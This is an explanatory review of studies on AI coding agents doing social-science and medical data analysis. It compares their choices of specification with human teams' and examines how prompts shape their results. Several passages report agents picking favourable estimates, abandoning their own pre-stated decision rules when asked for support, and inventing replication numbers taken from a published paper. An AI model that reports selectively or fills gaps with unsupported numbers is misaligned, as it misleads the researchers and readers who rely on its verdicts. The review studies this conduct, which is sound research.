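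These differences probably overstate how much more checking the agents do. The prompt required sensitivity analyses, and the human "plans" were model descriptions in a spreadsheet, which may have left out routine checks. For example, ordered logistic regression, which uses the ranking of survey answers, appears in no human plan and in 90% of Claude Code's. The gap is much smaller among specifications, where 2.5% of the humans' and 5.7% of Claude Code's used it or a closely related model.

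### Measuring how similar two analyses are

Comparing one fork at a time does not show how similar whole analyses are. For that, Alizadeh and colleagues calculated the Jaccard similarity of pairs of specifications, which is the number of options that both take divided by the number that at least one takes:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Suppose there are only three yes-or-no choices: whether to use ordinary least squares, cluster the standard errors and control for GDP. Specification A does all three, B does the first two and C does only the third. A and B share two of the three options, so their similarity is 0.67. A and C share one (0.33), and B and C share none (0). Options that neither specification takes are not counted, so two specifications don't score as similar merely because both leave out hundreds of possible variables.

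With 174 such choices, the medians are as follows:

| Pair of specifications | Median similarity |
|---|---|
| Codex and Codex | 0.70 |
| Codex and Claude Code | 0.55 |
| Human and human | about 0.45 |
| Claude Code and Claude Code | about 0.45 |
| Human and Codex | 0.45 |
| Human and Claude Code | 0.38 |

The two agents resemble each other more than either resembles the humans. Codex's specifications vary little, but a typical one is about as close to a human specification as two human specifications are to each other, so Codex seems to use a narrow range of methods well inside the range of human practice. Claude Code's specifications are as varied as the humans' but further from them. Of Codex's specifications, 96% have a similarity of 0.5 or more to at least one human specification, compared with 61% of Claude Code's.

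By this measure, Codex does not match human diversity. The claims that it does, and that Claude Code is nearly three times as diverse as humans, rest mainly on the number of specifications, which rises whenever an agent refits its preferred specification with a small change. In each group, between 26% and 35% of specifications are coded identically to another in the same group. But the largest set of identically coded specifications has 3 members among the humans, 17 for Codex and 18 for Claude Code.

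The medians depend on what counts as a choice. About 40 of the codes are individual countries. If two specifications use the same 13 countries but one uses ordinary least squares and the other logistic regression, they share 13 options out of 15 and have a similarity of 0.87. Many researchers would think choosing the estimator matters more than adding Belgium, but the formula gives them the same weight.

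Some of the distance between agents and humans also comes from how their choices were coded. When a human team used a composite outcome, the original coders marked each question in it. The questions in the agents' composites appear not to have been marked, because the agents' shares for the six single questions and the composite add up to exactly 100%, while the human shares add up to about 201%. This makes an agent's composite look less like a human one than it is. Claude Code also tended to select countries by a rule, such as long-standing membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A search for country names could miss samples defined that way.

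The text search clearly went wrong in at least one place. It labels 61% of Claude Code's specifications as belonging to runs that supported the hypothesis, but hand coding found only 2 such runs out of 20. Alizadeh and colleagues describe the codes as "automated approximations". Because the same search coded both agents, its mistakes could also make the agents look more alike than they are. Having the same people code a few dozen scripts from each group by hand would show how much of the pattern remains.

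### Why the finance agents looked narrower

The two studies' findings differ less on the spread of estimates than on the range of methods. In finance, the agents' estimates were mostly less spread out than the humans'. In the immigration data, Claude Code's estimates were also less spread out for three of the seven outcomes, even though it ran far more specifications than the human teams.

The most important difference is probably the number of estimates per run. Each finance agent reported one estimate per hypothesis, so any variety had to come from differences between runs. A single immigration run contributed up to 107 estimates, and much of the variety may lie within runs. If every run has the same main specification followed by 50 checks, the pooled specifications will look varied, even though 20 researchers who each report the main result will all have used the same method. A fairer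 comparison would use only the main specification from each immigration run. For stock and flow, at least, Claude Code's main specifications seem to follow a single default.

The type of agent does not fully explain the range of methods. Claude Code and Codex could explore the data and revise their approach, while the finance agents could not. The agents in Gao and Xiao's trading experiment could also do this, yet they all chose a trend regression.

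The coding schemes also differ. The finance study's seven forks for market efficiency can put different choices under one label and so hide variety, while the immigration study's 174 codes can record small differences. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a study of how to map agents' choices, notes that about a third of the 1,120 choices recovered in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues did not fit that experiment's fixed list. In the finance study, such choices would have received the nearest label.

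Finally, the tasks left different amounts of freedom. The finance task required an average annual change, while the immigration task required six outcomes, two kinds of immigration effect and a set of sensitivity analyses, so a run that followed instructions had to include some variety. Human analysts also respond to such constraints. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Huntington-Klein, Portner and McCarthy (2025) gave economists the same question in three stages with progressively less freedom. The interquartile range of their sample sizes fell from 295,187 to 29,144, and then to almost zero once everyone had the same cleaned data. So neither the finance result nor the immigration result is a fixed property of agents. Running the same agents on both tasks, with one main estimate per run, would help separate the effect of the field from that of the instructions.

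### Differences between models

An agent's defaults depend on the language model behind it. Gao and Xiao ran 100 Claude Code agents on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, which shows how far one price change predicts the next. All of the Opus agents used variance ratios. Finance researchers accept both measures. The program, prompt and data were the same, so the difference must come from the models. In an earlier version of the study, *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (2026), Gao and Xiao called such preferences "empirical styles".

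An agent's style of analysis can determine its answer. One hypothesis concerned growth in trading volume, which can be measured in dollars or in shares. Agents that used dollars found a rise of about 6.1% a year, and those that used shares found a fall of about 4.6%, which can happen when share prices rise. Of the 150 Claude agents, 60 chose shares, as did 34 of the 35 Codex agents that Gao and Xiao also ran. A researcher who asked Codex would therefore almost certainly have read that trading had fallen, while one who asked Claude Code would more likely have read that it had risen. The choice between dollars and shares explains 95% of the variance in the Claude agents' volume estimates. The two companies' agents agreed closely when the question was less ambiguous. Both found that the quoted spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, had shrunk by 6.2% a year.

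Bertran and colleagues found differences of this kind across four models and three datasets, in how agents prepared the data, specified the regression and calculated standard errors. The immigration study fits this pattern. Ordinary least squares appeared in 95% of Codex's runs and logistic regression in none, while each appeared in 70% of Claude Code's runs. But these two agents differ in their software and settings as well as their models, so the comparison does not isolate the model's effect.

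Models with similar skill can still differ a great deal in which analysis they choose when nobody has specified one. In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa gave six models 40 tasks in the statistical languages Stata, R and Python. Letting a model run and revise its code, instead of only writing it, raised the success rate from 84% to 97%. At that level, the models can hardly differ much in their ability to carry out a specified analysis.

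### Could shared defaults make research more uniform?

Many researchers now use the same few models. If most of them accept a model's defaults, a whole field's methods could become more alike without any researcher intending it. In *AI is turning research into a scientific monoculture*, Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden argue this more broadly about the social and behavioural sciences, though they focus mostly on researchers all studying AI. A study of 5,700 confidential grant submissions and 131,000 awards from two American funding agencies linked the use of language models to less original proposals, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026). But that study is about which projects scientists propose, so it does not show that their statistical methods are becoming more alike.

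Uniform methods would matter most when somebody combines many studies. If each study chooses its method independently, errors due to method partly cancel out, whereas errors due to a shared default do not. The arithmetic is the same as for workers clustered in towns. If the method errors in *n* studies have correlation ρ, together they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent studies, as far as that kind of error is concerned. With 100 studies and a correlation of 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration, the result is 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3. A hundred papers could agree with one another and still provide little more reassurance than three.

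Andy Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, has suggested that Claude Code would let one academic write "thousands of empirical papers" a year, according to Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*. Hall has since funded a project on whether AI is making social science more uniform, listed in *Our Free Systems Fall Grants program* (Hall, 2026).

Agents may also copy one another. When Gao and Xiao had their agents revise their work after a written review by another AI, the spread of estimates barely changed. They then showed the agents the five highest-rated reports, and the interquartile range of estimates fell by 80% to 99% among agents that settled on the same measure. The agents' switches between measures had little apparent logic. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had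 used shares switched to dollars. If agents treat published papers in the same way, a few prominent papers could set the method for many later ones.

AI reviewers could add to the pressure. Serafin Grundl compared Codex and Claude Code with human economists and found similar median estimates but more extreme results among the humans. The three AI models he then had review the submissions all ranked two versions of Codex first and second, Claude Code third and the humans last, according to *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. The agents' work may have been better. But if the reviewers were partly rewarding a familiar style, researchers who want their approval would have a reason to adopt it.

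There are also good reasons to doubt that research will become so uniform. These experiments give every run of an agent the same data, question and prompt, which removes most of the usual differences between researchers' work. In practice, researchers bring their own data and theories, and many will name the method they want. A shared default could also be an improvement. If it avoided a common human mistake, like the one behind the impossible declines in the finance study, it would make the literature more accurate as well as more uniform.

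Agents can also suggest many more options than they choose by default. When Gao and Xiao asked an agent to list possible choices for ten published papers, it listed 138 to 266 per paper. A second agent judged 952 of the 1,857 options valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. Few human teams would list that many. Whether agents narrow research therefore depends partly on whether researchers ask for alternatives or only a single answer, and on whether they publish what they get.

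Another possible remedy is to use several models. Gao and Xiao suggest that a group of different models may produce more varied analyses than repeated runs of one, and their results on trading volume support this. In the immigration data, however, 32 of the choices that human teams made appear in neither Claude Code's nor Codex's specifications, even though the two agents differ in many ways. Combining the agents' work would still leave out the measurement models that human teams used in about a quarter of their specifications.

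## How beliefs and wishes in the prompt change an analysis

Besides the question and the data, a researcher's prompt may state a belief about the answer or ask for a particular kind of result. Either can affect the agent's analysis at three stages.

Exploration is the choice of which specifications to fit. Suppose the researcher studying the training programme says she expects it to have raised wages. The agent fits a first model, finds no effect and tries again with only workers aged 25 to 54. If the first model had shown an effect, the agent might have stopped there. Selection is the choice of which fitted specification to report as the main result. An agent that has fitted 20 can report the most favourable one, and every number in its report will be correct. The verdict, which comes last, is the agent's conclusion about the hypothesis. Given the same estimated gain of 4% and p-value of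 0.13, one agent may write that the evidence does not support the hypothesis, and another that the evidence is broadly consistent with it.

The prompt's influence is easier to detect at some stages than at others. A reader can check a verdict against the estimates in the report. A reader can check how the agent selected results only if it kept the ones it did not report. Exploration is the hardest to judge, because even a complete log doesn't show what the agent would have tried under a different prompt. Researchers therefore study exploration by running the same agent many times and changing only the prompt.

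### Opposed beliefs, same data

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, four questions on which published research disagrees: whether immigration affects support for welfare programmes, coffee affects health, social media affects teenagers' mental health, and the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question they wrote short descriptions of two scientists with opposed beliefs. The two scientists disagree about the direction of the effect on immigration and coffee, while on social media and gut bacteria one believes in the effect and the other doubts it. Twenty agents received each description, 160 in all. Every agent was also told to analyse the data rigorously, and none was told to reach a particular result.

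Each agent worked in ten rounds. In each round it fitted ten models, looked at the results and decided what to change. After the last round it had to pick one of its 100 models as its headline finding. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. The results below cover the 137 final analyses that passed an AI review for serious errors.

For immigration, the agents estimated how much support for welfare programmes changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. Agents with the pro-immigration description tended to report increases, and those with the anti-immigration description tended to report decreases. The average gap was 0.020, or 2 percentage points of support. This was 72% of the gap between human teams with opposed beliefs, which was 0.028 among 42 of the teams that had analysed the same survey. The comparison is loose because nobody assigned the human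 teams their beliefs, so teams with different beliefs may also have differed in training or discipline.

The z-statistics of the two groups of agents differed by 5.7, much more than the 0.6 difference between the two groups of human teams. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values beyond about ±2 count as statistically significant at the 5% level.

Miao and colleagues then reshuffled the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year, which broke any real link between immigration and attitudes. The agents still produced a gap of 0.008 in the direction of their assigned beliefs. Both groups had the same reshuffled data, so the gap must come from how they analysed it. This gap was less than half the size of the one in the real data, perhaps because the real data contain stable differences between measures that a search can exploit.

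The other three questions showed the same pattern, and Codex, running GPT-5.4, produced a similar gap on the immigration question. A gap also remained when all the agents had to use the same outcome variable and immigration measure. Their remaining choices, such as countries, survey years, control variables and type of model, were enough to separate the two groups.

### How the gap grows during a run

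In the first round there was almost no gap on any of the four questions. The gap then widened from round to round, and again when the agents picked their headline findings. The agents knew their assigned belief from the start, so it seems to have caused this drift within a single run mainly through their reactions to results.

Two agents' notes on the immigration data show how this can happen. Both agents fitted a simple regression that pooled all the countries and found a small negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The agent with the anti-immigration description took this as evidence that immigration reduces support. The agent with the pro-immigration description noted that the estimates were mostly not significant, suspected that other differences between countries had distorted them, and planned to add separate constants for each country and survey year. Its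 objection is a good one that many reviewers would have raised, but the other agent had the same reason to doubt the result and accepted it.

Oddly, the adjustment was not one that usually helps the pro-immigration side. Miao and colleagues compared 4,392 specifications from the immigration task, including some from agents with no assigned belief. After allowing for the other choices, country constants made a positive estimate somewhat less likely (an odds ratio of 0.75). So the agent probably did not know where its objection would lead, and it didn't need to. About 29% of the 4,392 specifications gave a positive estimate. If an agent drew ten of them at random, the chance of at least one positive estimate would be

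1 − 0.71¹⁰ ≈ 0.97.

The models within a run are similar to one another, so the true chance is lower, but an agent with 100 models to choose from will usually have one that fits its assigned belief. It can end up with that model just by questioning unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones.

However, the agents tended to explore specifications that favoured their position on immigration. Specifications that used immigrant stock were much less likely to give a positive estimate (odds ratio 0.11), and those that used migration flow were much more likely to (5.3). Pro-immigration agents had 2.2 times the odds of using flow that anti-immigration agents had, and 0.62 times the odds of using stock. Across all recorded options, how strongly pro-immigration agents favoured an option correlated at 0.72 with how positive its results tended to be. A reader of a single report would see only that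 the agent had measured immigration by flow, which is normal.

Miao and colleagues attribute the gap's growth from round one to round ten to exploration, and the further increase from the round-ten average to the headline findings to selection. By this measure, both contributed substantially on all four questions. But the split depends on the starting point for selection, so any estimate of the shares is less reliable than the finding that both stages matter. Suppose the gap rises steadily from zero in round one to 0.010 in round ten and is 0.020 in the headline findings. By their method, each stage accounts for 0.010. Yet the agents could choose from all ten rounds, over which the average gap is 0.005. Measured from that average, selection accounts for 0.015.

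### From estimates to a verdict

Alizadeh and colleagues also ran their two immigration agents under two non-neutral prompts. The first added a belief by telling the agent to act as a social scientist who thinks immigration strongly reduces support for social policy and who favours tougher immigration laws. The second added a wish by asking the agent to try alternative defensible analyses and select the results that best fit the hypothesis. Each agent completed 20 runs with each prompt.

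The stated belief had no detectable effect on the estimates. The average standardised effect went from −0.008 to −0.007 for both Claude Code and Codex. Among the human teams, the third that most opposed immigration averaged −0.013 and the middle third −0.001. The number of runs that concluded in favour of the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which could easily be chance. But an experiment of this size can miss a large change in verdicts. Starting from 2 runs out of 20, the count would have had to reach 9 to differ significantly at the 5% level under Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small counts.

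Alizadeh and colleagues nevertheless write that the belief reorganised the agents' methods. For example, Claude Code included more countries, and Codex more often added constants for country and year. None of these individual changes was statistically detectable, and the two agents' changes were uncorrelated. With 193 recorded choices and only 20 runs per prompt, some large differences will appear by chance.

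The request for supportive results changed Claude Code's verdicts much more than its estimates. It supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs with the neutral prompt and in 18 of 20 with the request, while the share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose from 19% to 26%. Codex's supportive verdicts rose from 3 to 5, and its share of significantly negative estimates rose from 23% to 25%.

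Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change to missing decision rules. In some of its plans, Claude Code stated in advance what would count as support, such as significantly negative estimates for at least four of the six survey questions. Such rules were slightly less common when the prompt asked for support, and most of the supportive verdicts came from runs without a rule. The table divides the verdicts by whether the plan included a rule.

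| Claude Code's plan | Supportive verdicts, neutral prompt | Supportive verdicts, request for support |
|---|---|---|
| States a decision rule | 0 of 11 | at least 6 of 8 |
| States no decision rule | 2 of 9 | at least 10 of 12 |
| All runs | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The missing rules explain very little of the change. If the request had only raised the number of runs without a rule from 9 to 12, and 2 in 9 of those had still supported the hypothesis, there would have been about 2.7 supportive verdicts instead of 18. Nearly all of the increase was within each row. Runs that stated a rule went from never supporting the hypothesis to supporting it at least three-quarters of the time.

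Writing a rule into the plan apparently did not make the agent follow it in its conclusion. With the neutral prompt, 10 of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, while with the request, 2 did. In three runs, the agent openly relaxed its standard. In one, it introduced a new way of counting results after seeing them. In another, it preferred a loose count to the non-significant test that its plan had made primary. In the third, it relied on an estimate with a p-value of 0.10.

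The evidence in Alizadeh and colleagues does not fully separate bias in interpretation from bias in estimation, though they conclude that the bias lies only in interpretation. A typical Claude Code run with the neutral prompt produced about 53 estimates, of which roughly ten were significantly negative. An agent could produce the same 53 estimates and reach the opposite conclusion by relying on those ten. Comparing all the estimates would not detect this selection.

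The finding that Codex hardly responded is ambiguous in the same way. Codex's share of significantly positive estimates, which count against the hypothesis, fell from 16% to 5% when it was asked for supporting results. Alizadeh and colleagues read this as a sign that the request did not steer the agent's specifications, but a steered search would also produce fewer contrary results. The drop is small enough to be due to chance.

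Human teams' conclusions are also only loosely tied to their estimates. In the original immigration study, the share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions. Nobody has asked human teams for support in a comparable way, so it is unknown whether they would resist such a request better than Claude Code did.

### When the agent cannot choose the results

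Giving a model finished results and asking only for a description can isolate the last stage. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) wrote four summaries of a made-up study: one with a real effect, one in which a confounder (response length) explained the apparent effect, one with no effect in a large sample, and one with no clear effect in a sample too small to be conclusive. They combined each summary with four prompts and collected 30 responses per combination. An AI judge that knew the correct interpretation marked whether each response got the substance wrong. The table gives the share that did.

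| Results in the summary | Neutral prompt | Request for honesty | Request for positive signs | Request for harsh criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Confounded effect | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, large sample | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| No clear effect, small sample | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

The request for positive signs never led the model to misdescribe the confounded effect or the clear absence of an effect. Most of the responses behind the 100% in the last row erred in the opposite direction from the request, calling the result a credible null when the sample was too small to rule out an effect.

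This fits the idea that Claude Code's supportive verdicts depended partly on selecting among its estimates. A model given one fixed set of results had little opportunity to favour the user's view, but an agent with 50 estimates could choose those that supported it and still make only true statements. The comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments used different tasks and prompts. A direct test would give Claude Code the estimates from its neutral runs and ask for a verdict under each prompt.

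Researchers who worry about flattery may ask a model to be as critical as possible. In this experiment, that request led the model to reject a real and consistent effect in 29 of 30 responses, while the plain request for honesty caused no errors on the same results. The critical prompt told the model to look only for weaknesses, so a milder one might cause fewer errors.

### Requests for support in other tasks

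Bertran and colleagues compared beliefs and wishes in the same experiment. Their 4,946 runs covered three datasets: the red-card data, a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and American survey data on television news and political views. The agents ran on four models, two from Anthropic and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, and all agents given the same dataset had to estimate the same quantity. The prompts used five framings. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible, one described it as plausible, and two asked the agent to search for supportive analyses, one more forcefully than the other.

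Support for the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most forceful request than with the sceptical framing, depending on the dataset. These prompts differed in both the belief they expressed and the instructions they gave, but most of the gap came from the instructions, since results under the sceptical and favourable framings differed only modestly. An AI auditor rejected more than half of the runs in which the agent was asked to search for support, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

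The requests affected different stages of the analysis in different datasets. In the red-card and programming data, they lowered the reported p-values, so the agents must have explored or selected differently. In the television data, the p-values hardly depended on the framing, but support for the hypothesis still differed by 34 points, so more of that difference probably arose when the agents reached their verdicts.

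A wish can also lead an agent to report a result when the data or code needed to produce it are missing. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave Claude Code and Codex 221 tasks based on 54 published papers. Ten of the tasks lacked data or code, so the correct answer was that the result could not be reproduced. Both agents got all ten right when they had only the replication files. When they were also given the published paper and asked to find defensible analyses that matched it, accuracy on these tasks fell to 70% for Claude Code and 60% for Codex, because the agents filled the gaps with numbers from the paper.

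The request explains only part of this drop. Giving the agents the paper without asking them to match it had already reduced Claude Code's accuracy to 63% and Codex's to 90%. So the request seems to have made Codex worse and had no clear further effect on Claude Code. Each of these figures is based on ten tasks and three runs. On the full set of tasks, however, the request raised Codex's accuracy from 65% with the paper alone to 74%, apparently because the agent gave up less often.

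*Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) found that the two agents generally refused open requests to manufacture significant results, but did not refuse under every wording.

An agent that follows a researcher's request to support a hypothesis is consistent with her stated preference but departs from the field's convention that the evidence should decide the verdict. Readers usually don't know what she asked for, so Bertran and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their prompts along with their code and data.

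### Why a stated belief mattered in one study and not another

A stated belief changed the immigration results in Miao and colleagues' study but had no detectable effect in Alizadeh and colleagues' study, although both used the same survey programme. The most likely reason is that the agents worked under different rules. In the first study, they revised their models nine times in light of earlier results and then had to choose one. In the second, they wrote a plan before running anything and were told to follow it as written and not to tune the results. The belief had almost no effect in round one of the first study, so if an agent had kept to its first plan, there would have been little opportunity for the belief to affect its results. The agents in the second study had also read that an earlier study found no general effect.

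The two studies also measured different things. Miao and colleagues compared headline findings, so the gap they found includes the effect of choosing which estimate to headline. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged every estimate in a run, including dozens of routine checks, which dilutes the effect of a biased headline choice.

The prompts also differed in strength. Miao and colleagues describe their prompt as stating only a belief, but it also told the agents to approach the analysis from that perspective and to trust their own judgement about which findings matter. The agents received a reminder of this perspective at the start of every round, whereas in the other study the belief appeared once, at the beginning.

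The comparison groups also differ. If two opposed beliefs shift the results equally in opposite directions, the gap between them should be about twice the gap between either belief and a neutral prompt, but the shifts may not be equal. Most specifications in the immigration data give a negative estimate, so an agent told that immigration reduces support will often find confirmation in its first regression and have no reason to try others. An agent told the opposite will have more contrary estimates to explain away. Alizadeh and colleagues tested only the belief that the data tend to favour.

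Bertran and colleagues compared opposed beliefs and still found only modest differences, so opposition alone is not enough to produce a large gap. Their agents were free to explore but did not have to fit 100 models and pick one. The experiment also fixed the quantity to estimate, but this probably does not explain the modest differences, because the gap in the other experiment persisted when its agents had to estimate a fixed quantity. The main cause of that gap is therefore probably the requirement to fit many models and pick one.

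The choice of AI model could also matter. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 showed the gap, whereas the later study used Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The cleanest test would be to run one AI model on the immigration data with each of the two opposed beliefs and with a neutral prompt, otherwise varying only whether it follows a fixed plan or revises its statistical models for ten rounds.

### Beliefs that nobody put in the prompt

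An agent can also bring its own expectations, which the topic alone may trigger. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave agents identical data with different labels and no stated belief. In a medical task, agents used 20,000 invented patient records to judge whether an exposure causes throat cancer. Some were told the exposure was alcohol, some COVID-19 vaccination, and some an unnamed exposure X. In a second task, agents looked for manipulation in the same election returns, labeled as coming from the United States, Venezuela or an unnamed country. A third task concerned a military attack's chances of success.

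Before the experiment, Yang had each model compare claims in pairs to measure which ones it considered more likely. He then completed 1,800 runs with four agents, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In all three tasks, agents were most likely to answer yes when the label produced a claim the models already found plausible, less likely in the unnamed version, and least likely when the label made the claim implausible. The numerical estimates followed the same order.

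An analyst's conclusion can reasonably depend on prior belief, so two analysts can read the same evidence correctly and reach different conclusions. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a claim after seeing evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the data are six times as likely when an exposure is harmful as when it is harmless, an analyst who started with a 50% probability of harm should end at 86%, and one who started at 5% should end at 24%.

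Bayes' rule does not justify changing the method to suit the label. The medical records included doctor's visits and medication use from after the exposure. If the exposure makes people ill, it also changes how often they see a doctor, so an analysis that holds those visits constant removes part of the harm it is meant to measure. Proper adjustment gives an odds ratio of about 1.8 to 1.9, while some analyses that include the later variables show no harm. The decision to include them should depend on when they were recorded, not on whether the exposure is called alcohol or a vaccine. Yet in this task some agents searched more or chose different specifications depending on the label. The evidence for such changes was weaker in the other two tasks.

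Yang also tried versions of the medical task that specified the target quantity more fully and made it clearer that the visits and medication came after the exposure. The effect of the labels shrank but did not vanish. A researcher could go further and hide the labels from the agent until it has chosen a method, as some scientists already do when they blind their own analyses. But hiding what the exposure is also prevents the agent from using subject knowledge to choose sensible control variables.

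## How instructions are lost between plan, code and report

A stated preference affects a result only if the code that produces the numbers implements it. The researcher studying the training programme routinely clusters standard errors by town, so she may not think to mention it. She writes "no trimming", but that doesn't rule out capping. During a long session, the agent's software may shorten the conversation and lose the instruction. Or the agent may copy the instruction correctly into a plan and then write code that does something else, which is a silent decision if the report describes only the plan.

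The remedy depends on where the preference was lost. Even a highly capable agent can only guess at an instruction it never received. If the agent ignored a clear instruction, more detailed wording may not help, and somebody has to check the code.

### Reproducing 72 published coefficients

A published methods section is a useful test of loose instructions, because its authors presumably tried to make it complete. Alizadeh and colleagues asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce 72 country-level coefficients from the paper by Brady and Finnigan that the human immigration teams had also replicated. At the lowest of five information levels, the agents had only the data and the research question. Higher levels added the methods text, then the published results, then the original code, and finally the full replication package with web access. An exact match required the same significance marker,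 and the same odds ratio and z-statistic to three decimal places.

Without the original code, Claude Code matched fewer than 1% of the coefficients on average, even when it could see the published results. Codex averaged 1.1% when given the methods and 39.4% when also given the results. Two of the runs behind the 39.4% average matched at least 95.8% of the coefficients, and the others matched almost none. In the successful runs, Codex may have recovered the routine and rounding of the original Stata program, while in the others it wrote Python code that was consistent but different. With the original code, both agents matched everything except one significance marker that the published table appears to misprint.

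Agreement was much higher when a match required only the right sign and significance marker. Alizadeh and colleagues report 68.6% for Claude Code and 77.8% for Codex from "methods alone", and more than 91% whenever the agents knew the model. The phrase "methods alone" is ambiguous, and the lower figures may belong to the runs that had only the research question. This standard is easier to meet because a coefficient far from significance can change considerably and keep the same marker.

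Most of the persistent errors that they inspected came from gaps in the documentation. Neither the paper nor its supplement settles four choices:

- what to do with the code 999,996, which marks a missing household income in the 1996 survey
- how to record self-employment for people outside the labour force
- how to sort each survey's education codes into three categories
- which country to leave out as the reference when the model has a constant for each country

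The original code specifies all four of these choices, but the agents made them differently from run to run, and the sample size for each outcome varied by up to about 1,000 respondents. The reference country does not affect who is in the sample, so the variation must come from the other three choices.

The agents' instructions listed the relevant survey columns and category codes, and explained that the immigration figures were from one year before each survey. A reader of the paper would not have this help, so a researcher who gives an agent only a methods section should probably expect more variation.

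The jump to near-perfect reproduction shows that both agents can carry out a complete specification. It is weaker evidence that incomplete instructions caused all the earlier failures, because a finished script leaves almost nothing to interpret. A better test would give the agents a written description of the four missing choices without the code. If exact matches were still rare, gaps in the documentation could not explain all the failures.

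### Planned and fitted models

The agents in the main immigration experiment wrote their own plans, so they decided how complete their instructions were. Alizadeh and colleagues counted the planned models by multiplying the number of outcomes in each plan by the number of immigration measures. On average, human teams planned 9.8 models, Claude Code 20.3 and Codex 18.6. Human teams fitted 1.8 times as many models as they had planned and Claude Code 2.6 times as many, while Codex fitted about as many as it had planned.

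An agent can follow its plan and still have a ratio above 1, because the count of planned models leaves out sensitivity checks. For example, refitting a model 13 times, each time leaving out one of 13 countries, adds 13 fitted models but no planned ones. Claude Code's plans contained many sensitivity checks.

Codex's ratio of about 1.0 is an average that hides large differences between runs, so it doesn't mean that Codex kept to its plans either. Every Codex plan implied at least 14 models, but three runs returned only two each, and another returned 58. The three short runs are the clearest failures, since they cannot have reported most of the models they planned. Checking whether the other runs followed their plans would require matching each planned model with a fitted one.

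### Plans and code in a study of eye disease

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's plans with its code. The study used records of 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London for a form of macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The reference was a published analysis of the same data, with its code. That analysis had three outcomes: how long an eye took to reach good vision (at least 70 letters on a standard chart), how long it kept good vision, and how long it took to fall to 35 letters or fewer.

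The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, used in three modes. Chat could not run scripts on its own, Code could write and run them on the researchers' computer, and Cowork had the most freedom, including the choice of programming language. The researchers used three prompts. In one, they asked for research questions based on the data. In another, they gave the three outcomes and asked the agent to write an analysis plan and carry it out. In the last, they supplied a detailed plan based on the published methods. They ran each combination of mode and prompt three times, for a total of 27 runs, 18 of which involved an analysis.

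The early stages went well. The agent produced 18 research questions, and two reviewers gave these average scores of 4.2 out of 5 for importance, 3.5 for feasibility and 3.0 for novelty. The agent chose suitable methods, including Cox regression, in all nine of the plans it wrote itself. Cox regression estimates a hazard ratio, which describes how much faster an outcome occurs when some factor is higher. The simpler estimates of median time to each outcome were nearly identical in all 17 completed runs.

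Most of the failures were in the code for the Cox regressions. The reference analysis of time to good vision included 5,978 eyes and gave a hazard ratio of 1.434 for every five extra letters of starting vision. The table shows how many runs came close to these results. The last row omits one run with the agent's own plan because its original script crashed.

| | Agent's own plan | Supplied plan |
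|---|---|---|
| Completed, including one rerun | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Correct number of eyes | 2 of 9 | 7 of 8 |
| Hazard ratio close to the reference | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The seven runs with the wrong number of eyes under the agent's own plan all had 5,794. They used a strict inequality where the reference included the boundary value, which excluded 184 eyes. The mistake had little effect on the hazard ratio. Five of these runs reported 1.075 per letter, or 1.075⁵ ≈ 1.436 per five letters. A reader who checked only that estimate would not have noticed the missing eyes.

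The supplied plan included the boundaries, and nearly every run then got the sample right. The plan also included an instruction to leave the number of injections out of the regression, and the reason for it. The count builds up during treatment and partly reflects how the eye is responding, so including it changes the meaning of the hazard ratio for starting vision. Wu and colleagues report that the completed runs included the count anyway. Four of the eight gave hazard ratios between 1.219 and 1.264, while the other four stayed near 1.43. It is somewhat uncertain how often this error occurred, because Wu and colleagues describe the count as a required variable in a note to their results table.

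The plan also described a data layout that splits each eye's follow-up into intervals. Analysts often use this layout for factors that change over time, such as an injection count, so the agent may have reproduced a familiar pattern, including the part it had been told to omit. If so, the extra detail fixed one error but made another more likely. With so few runs, the fall from seven close hazard ratios to four could also be due to chance.

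Good plans did not reliably lead to good code. The most precise plan, from a Chat run, treated vision as a continuous measure in steps of five letters, but the script divided it into categories and crashed. The most detailed plan, from a Cowork run, excluded the injection count, but the code included it and gave a hazard ratio of 1.329. The least specific plan led to the correct sample and a hazard ratio of 1.427. Nine plans are too few to show that plan quality makes no difference, but these mismatches show that the code has to be checked as well as the plan.

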